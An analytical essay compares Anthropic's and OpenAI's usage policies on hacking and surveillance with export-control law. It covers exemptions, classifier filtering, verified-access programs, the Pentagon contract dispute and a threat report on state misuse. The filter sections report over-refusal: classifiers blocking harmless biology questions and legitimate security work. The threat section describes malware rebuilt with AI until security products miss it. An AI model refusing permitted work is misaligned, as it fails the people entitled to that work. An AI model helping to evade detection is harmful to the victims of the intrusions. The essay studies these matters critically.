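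Anthropic's guidance on AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, supports the lenient reading. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bars agents from installing malware "without authorization", a condition missing from the policy's malware item. But it also bars agents from running commands that attempt "privilege escalation or system exploitation", which testers do every day, without mentioning permission. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the guidance, explained that the examples do not replace the policy, so the policy's conditions should prevail.

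The exemption at the end of the cyber section removes most of the doubt. It protects "security research, testing, or tool development" that complies with the law and meets one of three conditions:

- the user does the work on systems that the user owns or operates
- the system's owner has authorized it
- it falls within an authorized bug bounty program or a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets a company's terms for outsiders who report flaws

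The exemption covers the whole section, including the items on malware and denial-of-service attacks, so the bank can run its ransomware exercise.

The first condition is loose because it covers tool development "conducted on systems you own", which limits where the developer works but not where the tool will be used. FinFisher's engineers presumably wrote FinSpy on the company's own computers, and making spyware for a police customer can be legal. The exemption might therefore cover their work if the policy had no separate section on surveillance.

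Whether the exemption covers independent researchers depends on where the flaw is. A researcher who studies a messaging app on her own phone owns the system she is testing, even if the app's maker objects. If the flaw is in the maker's servers, she needs the maker's permission or a bug bounty program that covers the servers.

The exemption that the Wassenaar members adopted in 2017 depends on whether the person who receives the information will help to fix the flaw, regardless of how the researcher found it. Anthropic's exemption depends instead on permission for the work itself. A researcher who stumbles on a flaw in a foreign company's server can explain it to the company without an export license, but she can't use Claude to explore it further until the company agrees. The section doesn't stop her from using Claude to write the report.

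### Anthropic's rules on watching people

The surveillance section prohibits users from targeting or tracking people or their property without their consent, whether by monitoring their location, movements, biometrics, communications, online activities or associations. Unlike the EU AI Act's ban on real-time identification, the section covers the analysis of old data as well as live monitoring.

A husband who owns his wife's phone satisfies the cyber section, but the surveillance section also requires her consent, so he can't use Claude to build an app that secretly monitors it.

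The consent rule works less well for a bank monitoring an intruder in its network, because the intruder hasn't consented. Anthropic surely didn't intend the rule to protect intruders. The section exempts "authorized security research", but responding to a break-in is not quite research.

Cornelißen (2026) concluded in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a product that analyzes individual employees' communications needs their consent or another sound legal basis. For this kind of monitoring, Claude's usage policy mentions only consent, so an employer with another legal basis may still be violating the policy. The guidance on agents is looser, because it bars monitoring people "without notification or consent", which suggests that notifying staff is enough. The policy itself accepts either notification or consent for scoring people by their trustworthiness or social behavior.

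#### Building surveillance tools

Another item forbids users to "build, improve, or enhance the surveillance capabilities" of tools designed for the uses that the section prohibits. It is the closest item in either policy to the 2013 Wassenaar control because it covers makers of spying equipment as well as users. But it defines the tools by their prohibited use instead of by technique. A fuzzer or an exploit generator is not designed to track anyone, so the item does not cover most of the research tools that the Wassenaar wording covered.

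Anthropic's ban on surveillance-tool work applies only when the work affects the tool's surveillance capabilities. A spyware company could therefore use Claude to fix its payroll software, and Anthropic confirms elsewhere in the policy that it doesn't ban whole industries. Executive Order 14093, by contrast, makes a vendor's record a reason not to buy from that vendor.

The phrase "designed for" raises the same uncertainty as the older phrase "specially designed". Suppose a company makes devices that inspect internet traffic to help phone companies manage their networks, and a state-owned phone company asks for a new feature that maps who talks to whom. The original device was not designed for surveillance, but the modified one arguably is. An engineer who sees only a request for a new database table may not know what the feature is for.

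Someone who writes exploits and sells them to a spyware vendor may also be covered by neither of the two sections. An exploit doesn't track anyone, and the seller can write it on a computer he owns. His best defense against the malware item would be that he is doing security research, and Anthropic couldn't tell otherwise without knowing the buyer.

#### An exemption that may exempt nothing

The surveillance section ends with two exemptions. One covers tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. The other covers a list of activities, including content moderation, legal research by courts or police, authorized security research and journalism, but only if they are "not used for the purposes prohibited above".

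Read literally, this condition cancels the exemption, because a journalist needs the exemption only when her work serves a prohibited purpose, and the condition excludes that work. For example, she might ask Claude to work out from flight records where a spyware executive's private jet has been. The section forbids tracking his property without his consent, so the exemption doesn't cover her request.

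A more generous reading is that "purposes" means the ends that tracking serves, such as policing, censorship or harassment. The journalist could then follow the jet to inform her readers, while a police force couldn't avoid the ban by calling its work research. Anthropic probably meant something like this, because otherwise it had no reason to mention journalism. The list may also show the company's reviewers that following a public figure's movements isn't automatically suspicious. But a newspaper's lawyer couldn't rely on it with much confidence.

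### OpenAI's shorter text

OpenAI forbids the destruction, compromise or breach of "another's system or property", and gives "malicious or abusive cyber activity" as an example. A bank that tests its own network is outside the clause because the system isn't someone else's. A tester hired by the bank is working on another's system, and the clause doesn't mention authorization. OpenAI almost certainly doesn't mean to ban this work, since "breach" suggests a lack of permission and few people would call a contracted test malicious or abusive. But if the company suspended the tester's account, he would have no explicit exemption to cite.

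OpenAI's short wording names no techniques, so it can't accidentally describe a debugger, and an attacker can't escape it by switching methods. The words "malicious or abusive" would also separate FinFisher from a testing firm, which the 2013 definition could not do. But the policy defines neither word, and they mostly express a conclusion that someone has already reached on other grounds. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about the same request for an exploit.

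OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't specify what users may not test. The next item on the list forbids "circumventing our safeguards", which suggests that the ban concerns tests of OpenAI's own models. The word "safety" also suggests this, since it is the usual word for tests of how an AI model behaves, while looking for flaws in computer systems is called security testing. But the list covers what customers may use OpenAI's services for, so the item could also apply to someone who uses ChatGPT to probe a stranger's website.

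On the wider reading, "unsolicited" is probably stricter than "unauthorized". A company that runs a bug bounty has solicited tests. A researcher who studies an app on her own phone has authorized the work herself, but the app's maker has not asked her to do it. Anthropic's exemption would cover her, but she might be breaking OpenAI's rule.

OpenAI expressly permits "research" only in the part of its policy about training AI models. Customers may use its models for research and software development as long as this doesn't help build a competing model. This permission doesn't override the rules on hacking.

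#### Privacy and biometrics

OpenAI's privacy clause forbids attempts to aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute people's "private or sensitive information without their authorization". Like Anthropic's surveillance section, it requires authorization from the person whose information is at stake, so it applies to the husband even though he owns the phone. It is narrower than Anthropic's section because it doesn't cover public information. This limit is harder to apply than it sounds, since someone who combines enough public posts can often find out where a person lives.

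The policy then lists what customers may "never" do. Several of these bans closely follow those in the EU AI Act, with some differences. OpenAI bans any facial recognition database without the consent of the people in it, however the customer collected the faces. Its ban on real-time identification has none of the Act's exceptions for police. But the policy allows OpenAI to grant partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions" without specifying which ones, so "never" may not be absolute.

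Anthropic's policy also borrows from the EU AI Act. Its ban on sorting people by biometric data lists nearly the same sensitive characteristics as the Act's. Its ban on inferring emotions has the Act's exception for medical and safety reasons but applies everywhere, whereas the Act's and OpenAI's bans cover only work and education.

The table lists the main clauses. Each company decides whether a user has met its conditions, and OpenAI requires its prior approval for police and intelligence work.

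| Policy | Activity | Trigger words | What makes it a violation | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Finding or exploiting flaws | "Discover or exploit" | No authorization from the system's owner | Authorized or in-house security work |
| Anthropic | Interception and monitoring tools | "Create or install" | No authorization from the system's owner | The same |
| Anthropic | Malware | "Create or distribute" | Nothing further in the item, though the heading refers to authorization | The same |
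| Anthropic | Phishing and other fraud | "Undertake, facilitate, or generate content" | Nothing further | None |
| Anthropic | Tracking a person | "Target or track" | No consent from that person | Agreed tracking, and listed activities such as journalism if they serve no prohibited purpose |
| Anthropic | Surveillance tools | "Build, improve, or enhance" | The tool is designed for a prohibited use | The same |
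| Anthropic | Revealing who is behind an anonymous account | "Identify, unmask, or locate" | An aim to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm | The same |
| OpenAI | Attacks on systems | "Destruction, compromise, or breach" | The system belongs to someone else | None in general |
| OpenAI | Safety tests | "Unsolicited" | Nobody asked for the test | None in general |
| OpenAI | Personal information | "Aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" | The information is private or sensitive, and the person has not authorized it | None in general |
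| OpenAI | Police and intelligence work | "Purposes" | OpenAI has not approved it | Approval for a particular customer and use |

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has forbidden covert tracking since at least September 2023. In a list of rules about deceptive content, its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned tracking a person's location, behavior or communication without consent. Businesses also could not gather information on people in order to "track, target or report on their identity". Taken literally, this rule barred a newspaper from using Claude to find out who owned a shell company. The policy's cyber rules were a few lines among the bans on spam and scams.

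In June 2024 Anthropic added a section on surveillance, criminal justice, policing and censorship to its policy. The *Usage Policy* (2024) banned tracking someone's physical location, emotional state or communication without consent. It did not mention building surveillance tools, unmasking anonymous people or analyzing past data.

Anthropic moved its cyber rules into a section on privacy but kept them broad. They forbade violating the "security, integrity, or availability" of any network, computer or device. The US license exception ACE had used almost the same phrase since 2022, but only for acts that the owner, operator or administrator had not authorized. Anthropic left out that condition and did not exempt security research, so a penetration tester had to argue that authorized testing did not "violate" security.

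Claude was becoming able to write whole programs and operate a computer. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a separate cyber section in its usage policy, citing the risk of malware and large-scale attacks. *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* reported that the section was headed "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems". In its announcement, Anthropic said it still supported work that strengthened security, such as finding flaws "with the system owner's consent".

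Anthropic also shortened its rules on policing that year. The 2024 version had banned official law-enforcement uses except for back-office work and the search for missing persons. Anthropic said these exceptions had made it hard to tell what was allowed, and that the new wording did not change the substance of the rules. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* described a report that law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by the policy.

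The version in force since 12 November 2026 adds "Without Authorization" to the cyber heading. Its tracking ban covers twice as many kinds of monitoring as the 2024 one and includes stored data. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the revision as mostly a clarification of existing rules, informed by surveillance misuse the company had seen during the past year. Cornelißen noted that putting an old rule into explicit wording still has consequences, because a customer or a company's own lawyers can now quote it.

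The same revision removed journalism from the list of high-risk uses, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Under the 2024 policy, automatically published journalism was on that list, so a qualified professional had to review it before publication.

Anthropic's cyber rules have become clearer for professionals, but the company now needs less evidence to suspend a user. In 2023 it reserved the right to act if it discovered a violation, and in 2024 if it learned of one. Now it may act if it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy.

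### Four users under both policies

When a bank hires a penetration tester to break into its phones and network, Anthropic's cyber exemption covers the exploit and any hidden program he installs, because the bank has authorized the work. If he reads an employee's private messages to impress the client, the surveillance section applies, because he is monitoring her communications without her consent.

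The tester has more trouble if the bank also wants to know whether its staff would fall for a fake e-mail. Anthropic's fraud section forbids users to generate content for phishing, social engineering or malware, or to create web pages that mimic real ones. That section has no exemption, and the exemption in the cyber section begins with the words "This section", so it doesn't extend to fraud. The cyber section therefore allows authorized social engineering, while the fraud section forbids it. A sensible reviewer would let it pass, since the bank's staff are not victims of a fraud. OpenAI forbids "fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" without qualification, so the tester again depends on the reviewer's judgment.

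A journalist brings a phone that she thinks is infected to a spyware forensics laboratory. She owns the phone and agrees to the examination, which satisfies both of Anthropic's tests. The analysts can run the malicious picture on the laboratory's own test phone. Taking apart someone else's spyware is not creating malware, and OpenAI's clause doesn't apply because nobody is attacking another person's system.

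Sharing the sample is less clearly allowed. Anthropic forbids users to "distribute" malware, and its exemption covers research, testing and tool development but doesn't explicitly include sharing samples. The Wassenaar drafters left spyware itself off the control list so that analysts could share samples. The analysts can e-mail the sample without Claude's help, but a laboratory that used an AI agent to sort its samples and send them to partners would have to rely on a broad reading of "research".

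The analysts may also want to examine the servers that collect the stolen messages. Logging in to a badly protected one would be unauthorized access under Anthropic's policy and probably a breach of someone else's system under OpenAI's. Neither policy treats a spyware vendor's server differently from a hospital's, which is defensible because the analysts could be wrong about whose server it is.

After a break-in, an analyst tries to identify the attacker by linking an online nickname to forum posts, an old e-mail address and finally a real name. Anthropic's rule on unmasking people applies only if she wants to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the person she identifies. Warning other victims is none of these. Giving the name to the police may lead to an arrest, which the attacker would certainly consider harm, but the rule's example is doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to hurt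 them), so it is evidently aimed at private revenge.

The general ban on tracking is a bigger obstacle because it applies regardless of motive. She is following a person's online activities and associations without consent. The exemption for "authorized security research" may help, but the bank can authorize her to study only its own records, and nobody can authorize her to study the attacker's life on forums that belong to other people.

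OpenAI's policy is stricter here. A hacker's real name and address are private information, he hasn't authorized anyone to compile them, and the policy has no exemption for security research. If she is preparing a file for the police, her work could also count as "law enforcement" use, which requires OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had required approval only for national security and intelligence work.

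She can lower the risk under both policies by tracing an attack to an organization, such as a company or a military unit, instead of a person. This does not track an individual, and it is enough for many clients.

Apart from the executive's jet, the hardest case for a reporter is deception. Suppose the reporters who posed as brokers to expose First Wap had asked Claude to write a website for their invented brokerage. Anthropic forbids users to create fake organizations to mislead people about their origin. The exemption for journalism is in the surveillance section and doesn't extend to this rule. A related rule against disinformation exempts only parody, satire and fiction. OpenAI forbids "deceit" and impersonation, also without an exception for the press.

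The policies also create a problem for journalists who work with leaked documents. Anthropic's privacy section forbids users to solicit confidential data without permission, but investigative reporters do this as part of their job. OpenAI's privacy clause concerns information about individuals, so it would cover a leaked list of surveillance targets but not a leaked price list. A journalist would have to identify the targets before they could give her permission to analyze their data.

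### Contracts are not export law

Comparing these clauses with the Wassenaar control helps to find drafting mistakes, but misreading a usage policy has different consequences. A researcher who misread the 2013 entries risked prosecution, whereas one who misreads a usage policy risks losing her account and can often switch to another company's model or an open one that runs on her own computer. Few customers would pay for legal advice on a usage policy the way HP did over the Tokyo contest. A company that has built its product on Claude has more to lose, because a suspension could suddenly stop its business.

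AI companies can also correct mistakes much faster. The Wassenaar members took four years to exempt bug reports, while OpenAI's list of policy changes has 14 entries since February 2021. Anthropic published its latest policy 35 days before it took effect, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice. Neither policy guarantees this much notice, so either company could also tighten a rule overnight.

Neither company published a draft and invited comments, as BIS chose to do in 2015. Anthropic does credit customer feedback for some changes, such as relaxing its ban on political content in 2025 after users complained that the ban hampered policy research and civic education. But large customers can get a hearing more easily than a freelance researcher can, and outsiders can't read the requests, whereas lawyers and members of Congress could read the comments BIS received and use them against the rule.

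A usage policy is also interpreted mainly by the company that wrote it, whereas each Wassenaar member state interprets the control list for itself. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are written as a contract that includes the usage policy, so a customer could in principle take a dispute to court. But a customer who had lost an account would have to argue against a clause that allows suspension on suspicion. Anthropic publishes reports on the misuse it finds, but these mostly cover clear abuse and include little about borderline work such as tracing an attacker.

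The timing also differs, because an exporter who applies for a license gets an answer before the export. OpenAI once had a similar system, in which developers had to wait for approval of their applications until October 2022 and register them until November 2022. It then replaced registration with automated and manual checks for violations. Most customers now learn whether a borderline use is acceptable only when a filter blocks it or the company restricts their account. Even a block is not a clear answer, because Anthropic's policy states that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules.

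## Deciding individual cases: filters, verified researchers and government customers

The people who write a usage policy make few of the decisions under it. Automatic filters screen what users type, reviewers choose which security professionals may work with fewer blocks, and negotiators agree on separate terms with some governments. These decisions often depend on something other than the written clause, because the company can't easily establish the facts needed to apply it.

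### Filters and legitimate security work

Most of Anthropic's cyber rules apply only when the system's owner has not authorized the work. A filter can't determine from a request whether the owner has. The bank's tester and the spyware company would ask for help with the malicious picture in much the same words, so the filter has to react to the technique. The 2013 Wassenaar definition was also based on technique, and filters, like that definition, catch legitimate work.

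Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model's answer if the work looks dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding flaws in software. They also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic accepts these errors as a safety margin to reduce the chance that a harmful request gets through.

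The company made this margin much wider when it released Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, in June 2026. Later that month it added another classifier, which it said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When a request to Fable 5 triggers a filter, the user sees a notice and an older model answers instead.

Security professionals had been complaining since the spring. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in April, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began blocking exploit development tasks that had worked days earlier. One user, Tim Becker, got the same error in each of several sessions he tried to resume. Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security startup, said that asking Anthropic's Fable 5 to "write secure code" was enough to get him moved to the weaker model, according to The Context (2026). He thought the filter was reacting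 to keywords. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

These accounts don't show how often filters err, but a small test on the website seconds0 gives some idea of how they err. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including every one on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. The older model answered all 120. The filter evidently reacted to biology as a subject, since a school question is no more dangerous than a question about viruses. Fable 5 blocked none of the 15 textbook questions on computer security, so the people most likely to run into the cyber filters are those doing practical work.

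OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives more precise figures for how often the company's models completed requests for advanced work such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% under normal safeguards and 2.0% with the filter around the model removed, as OpenAI does for approved defenders. Nearly all the refusals therefore came from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model, completed 95.0%.

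In one of OpenAI's examples, the user wants a program that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. Both a thief and a tester who imitates one need such a program. The evaluation doesn't separate legitimate from abusive requests, so it measures how much advanced work each model refuses, not how often a refusal is wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work.

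### Why most flags can be wrong

When abuse is rare, even an accurate filter can flag more legitimate requests than abusive ones. Suppose a hypothetical AI company receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are abusive. Its filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 abusive requests and 999 legitimate ones, so under 9% of its flags are correct.

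The share of correct flags depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Out of 100,000 requests | Abusive requests | Wrongly flagged share of the rest | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 100 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| A more precise filter | 100 | 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| Accounts already under suspicion | 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
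| Customers the company has vetted | 10 | 1% | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

Even if the filter wrongly flagged only a tenth as many legitimate users, half of its flags would still be wrong. The share of correct flags rises much more if the filter examines a group in which abuse is common, which is a good reason to look at suspicious accounts over weeks before punishing anyone. If the company suspended every account that its filter flagged in the basic example, it could lock out ten legitimate users for each abuser. This supports Anthropic's statement that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

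The one real figure Anthropic has given is that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. If filters triggered in 5% of sessions and one session in 1,000 were abusive, at most one in 50 flagged sessions would be abusive. The real rate of abuse may be quite different, and the filters cover biology as well as hacking.

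The last row of the table supports the case for verified-access programs. If a company has vetted its customers well and abuse among them is very rare, almost every flag is a mistake, so relaxing the filter reduces protection only slightly. This argument doesn't hold if the vetting is poor.

### Who gets verified access

Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its author was blocked by Claude one morning and had Anthropic's approval by that afternoon. It also reports that OpenAI limited its specialized cyber model to verified defenders about two weeks after Anthropic's program started. OpenAI's program, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products.

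Both companies divide their programs into tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which describes the rules in force since October 2026, and on OpenAI's help pages.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Identity, account security, a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
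| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations only | The same, plus background checks on staff and evidence of real testing work | Penetration testing, exploit development, for up to 75 people |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations only | An in-depth review together with the US government | Testing systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and adults on paid plans | Identity, intended use, and a hardware security key for individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models |
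| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations, with rare exceptions | Stronger verification and access controls | Penetration testing, exploit development, specialized cyber models |

Anthropic requires individuals to show a passport or similar document, and may ask for a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs public evidence of its standing, such as a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalog or accreditation by a testing body. A smaller firm without this evidence can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, and supplies a redacted report or client reference. A company's own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and Anthropic relies on this general promise instead of judging each test.

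Even strong evidence of legitimate work can mislead. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an attacker, apparently linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Criminals may also take over an approved account. One of the group's attackers used a stolen access key for an AI service for about three weeks, so Anthropic has reason to require participants to replace such keys at least every seven days.

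### Who is left out

A freelance penetration tester can get only Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, and neither is meant for penetration testing. She can't qualify as a small firm under Anthropic's rules because she doesn't have a second certified tester. OpenAI also gives individuals less on its newest models, because it keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for anyone without Daybreak Red.

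Client work needs further permission. Anthropic's approval covers security work on the organization's own systems and independent bug bounty research. A firm that tests a bank must have the bank's authorization, be admitted to the program itself and get separate approval to serve clients. The bank may receive finished reports but may not use the model through the firm. The spyware laboratory in the earlier example might also need approval to serve clients, if the journalist whose phone it examines counts as a customer. OpenAI lets participants test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, but it forbids them from extending Daybreak to customers or "customer-facing workflows". That wording may leave testers unsure whether they can use Daybreak to write a client's report.

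Some work that the usage policy allows stays blocked in the program. The online shop that wants to flood its own website before a big sale may do so under Anthropic's policy, but the program prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier, so the filter may still stop it. Ransomware exercises have a similar problem. In an e-mail that Fintable (2026) published in September, Anthropic told an applicant that ransomware development would remain blocked even after approval. Red Team Access, introduced a month later, includes imitating real attackers, so a bank's testers might now get further with these exercises.

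An applicant's location and clients also matter. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for turning applicants down, including the legal environment where an organization operates, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police. The last reason would exclude many spyware vendors, and perhaps some honest firms that test police networks.

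Some people fail verification for reasons unrelated to their work. OpenAI requires individuals to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the bug bounty hunter Yasser Alenezi wrote that his check kept failing and restarting. Another researcher wrote in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that OpenAI had turned him away although his identity check succeeded, and that support staff told him they could not escalate his case. Anthropic had verified him instantly. Both posts may reflect software faults that OpenAI has since fixed, but they show that access for authorized testing can depend on whether the verification software works.

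Neither program helps reporters or relaxes the rules on watching people. An analyst with Defense Access can use Claude to take apart an attacker's malware, but she has no more freedom than before to follow the attacker's activity across online forums.

### Verified access and license exceptions

These programs loosen a broad restriction for people with good reasons, as license exceptions do in export law, but they work more like licenses because people who want verified access have to apply and wait. Under License Exception ACE, which BIS created in 2021 for cybersecurity exports, the exporter decides whether the conditions are met and goes ahead. The programs are faster than BIS, whose reviewing departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

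Once approved, a participant can do many jobs without asking again. Italy's global license gave Hacking Team the same freedom, so officials had no reason to review each customer. Anthropic reduces the risk of missing misuse by requiring most participants to let it retain their data for monitoring. A participant who misuses the program can lose access, a lighter penalty than the prosecution an exporter can face for misreading ACE.

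ACE does not test professional standing, so it treats a lone researcher in Canada the same as a large company there. The AI companies prefer organizations because company registers, certificates and past reports give them something to check. This makes the programs harder to abuse but also favors the firms that could have afforded export lawyers in 2015.

OpenAI's terms for Daybreak come closest to ACE. Participants must accept a separate Cyber Abuse Policy, which bans compromising the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of an information system. It also bans dual-use work done with malicious intent, "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". The cyber clause in OpenAI's general usage policy doesn't mention authorization, so participants get a clearer rule than ordinary customers. The ban on exceeding authorization would also cover the bank's tester who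 reads an employee's private messages.

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered to selected partners. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States, much as the deemed-export rule does for controlled know-how. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

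### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

Governments usually negotiate with an AI company instead of applying through a web page. The Defense Department began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the appeals court's opinion as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The surveillance prohibition was much narrower than Anthropic's public policy, which forbids tracking any person without consent.

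Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials in January 2026 to write AI contracts that permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept those terms. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered Claude removed from military systems within 180 days.

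Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of them was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but she did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). Under her order, the Pentagon may still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it may not tell its contractors to cut off unrelated business with Anthropic.

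The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

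The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) points out. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

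### Who should define lawful surveillance

The US government argues that it should not need a supplier's permission for what its agencies do. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", and that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal.

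Voters can remove a president and courts can strike down a surveillance program, but neither can remove Anthropic's managers or make them write a better policy. A vendor that interprets its own prohibition could also withdraw a tool from soldiers who believe they are acting lawfully.

Anthropic's side doubts that the law is enough. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief supporting the company that described how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT (2026)). An agency might lawfully hold location records, travel bookings and social media posts for millions of people. Analysts could read only a small share of these records, but a model could join them into a profile of each person, and the agency might need no new legal power to do so.

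If mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, as Parnell said, a contract that forbids it should barely restrict the Pentagon further. But the contract would make Anthropic a second judge of what counts as mass surveillance, and the Pentagon objected to that. Someone has to judge, because the term doesn't specify how many people an agency may profile or whether searching data it already holds counts.

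Anthropic also objects to the penalty. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Guariglia, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, agrees that the government should not punish a company for declining to help with mass surveillance. That argument holds regardless of who should define lawful surveillance, because a customer who dislikes a vendor's terms can buy elsewhere.

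An "any lawful use" clause is easy for officials to apply, but a company that offered it to every government would be selling to the customers the Wassenaar drafters meant to restrict sales to. Limits set by the company avoid this problem, but they depend on the judgment of a business that also wants the contract.

Vague limits also cause trouble with domestic customers. Before the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors who worked with federal law enforcement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington*. Two senior officials worried that the company could refuse customers for political reasons because it had not defined the "domestic surveillance" it banned. Halvar Flake had made nearly the same complaint about the Wassenaar control, but he feared selective enforcement by governments.

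### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's current policy allows contracts that adapt the restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate to reduce the harm. The clause covers only "certain governmental customers", which it doesn't name. OpenAI requires approval for police and intelligence work and can grant exceptions to some of its other restrictions. Its earlier rules banned only "unauthorized" surveillance. The Decoder noted that this left room for police with legal authority.

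Outsiders can't tell from either policy which governments have special terms or what those terms allow. ACE is stricter towards governments than towards private buyers in many countries because governments are the main customers for spyware. The AI companies' contracts, by contrast, can give an agency permissions that ordinary customers can't get. Human Rights Watch has demanded that the EU publish the customer and outcome of each export license, and similar disclosure about these contracts would be just as useful.

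### What Anthropic's investigators found

The September 2026 threat report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases and says they are not typical misuse. The cases therefore show what enforcement can find, but not how much it misses or how many legitimate accounts it suspends by mistake.

One group's malware fits the 2013 definition of intrusion software almost word for word. The group, whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, used AI to check whether security products had detected the malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. It also linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in bulk, while suppressing read receipts that might have warned the victims. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

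In Mali, a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile phone companies and compiles dossiers on people, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. In China, one office and an AI assistant replaced many teams of analysts in gathering intelligence on religious affairs, and together they produced thousands of investigations a month. Chinese officials also used Claude to rate the political sensitivity of social media posts and pick people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring.

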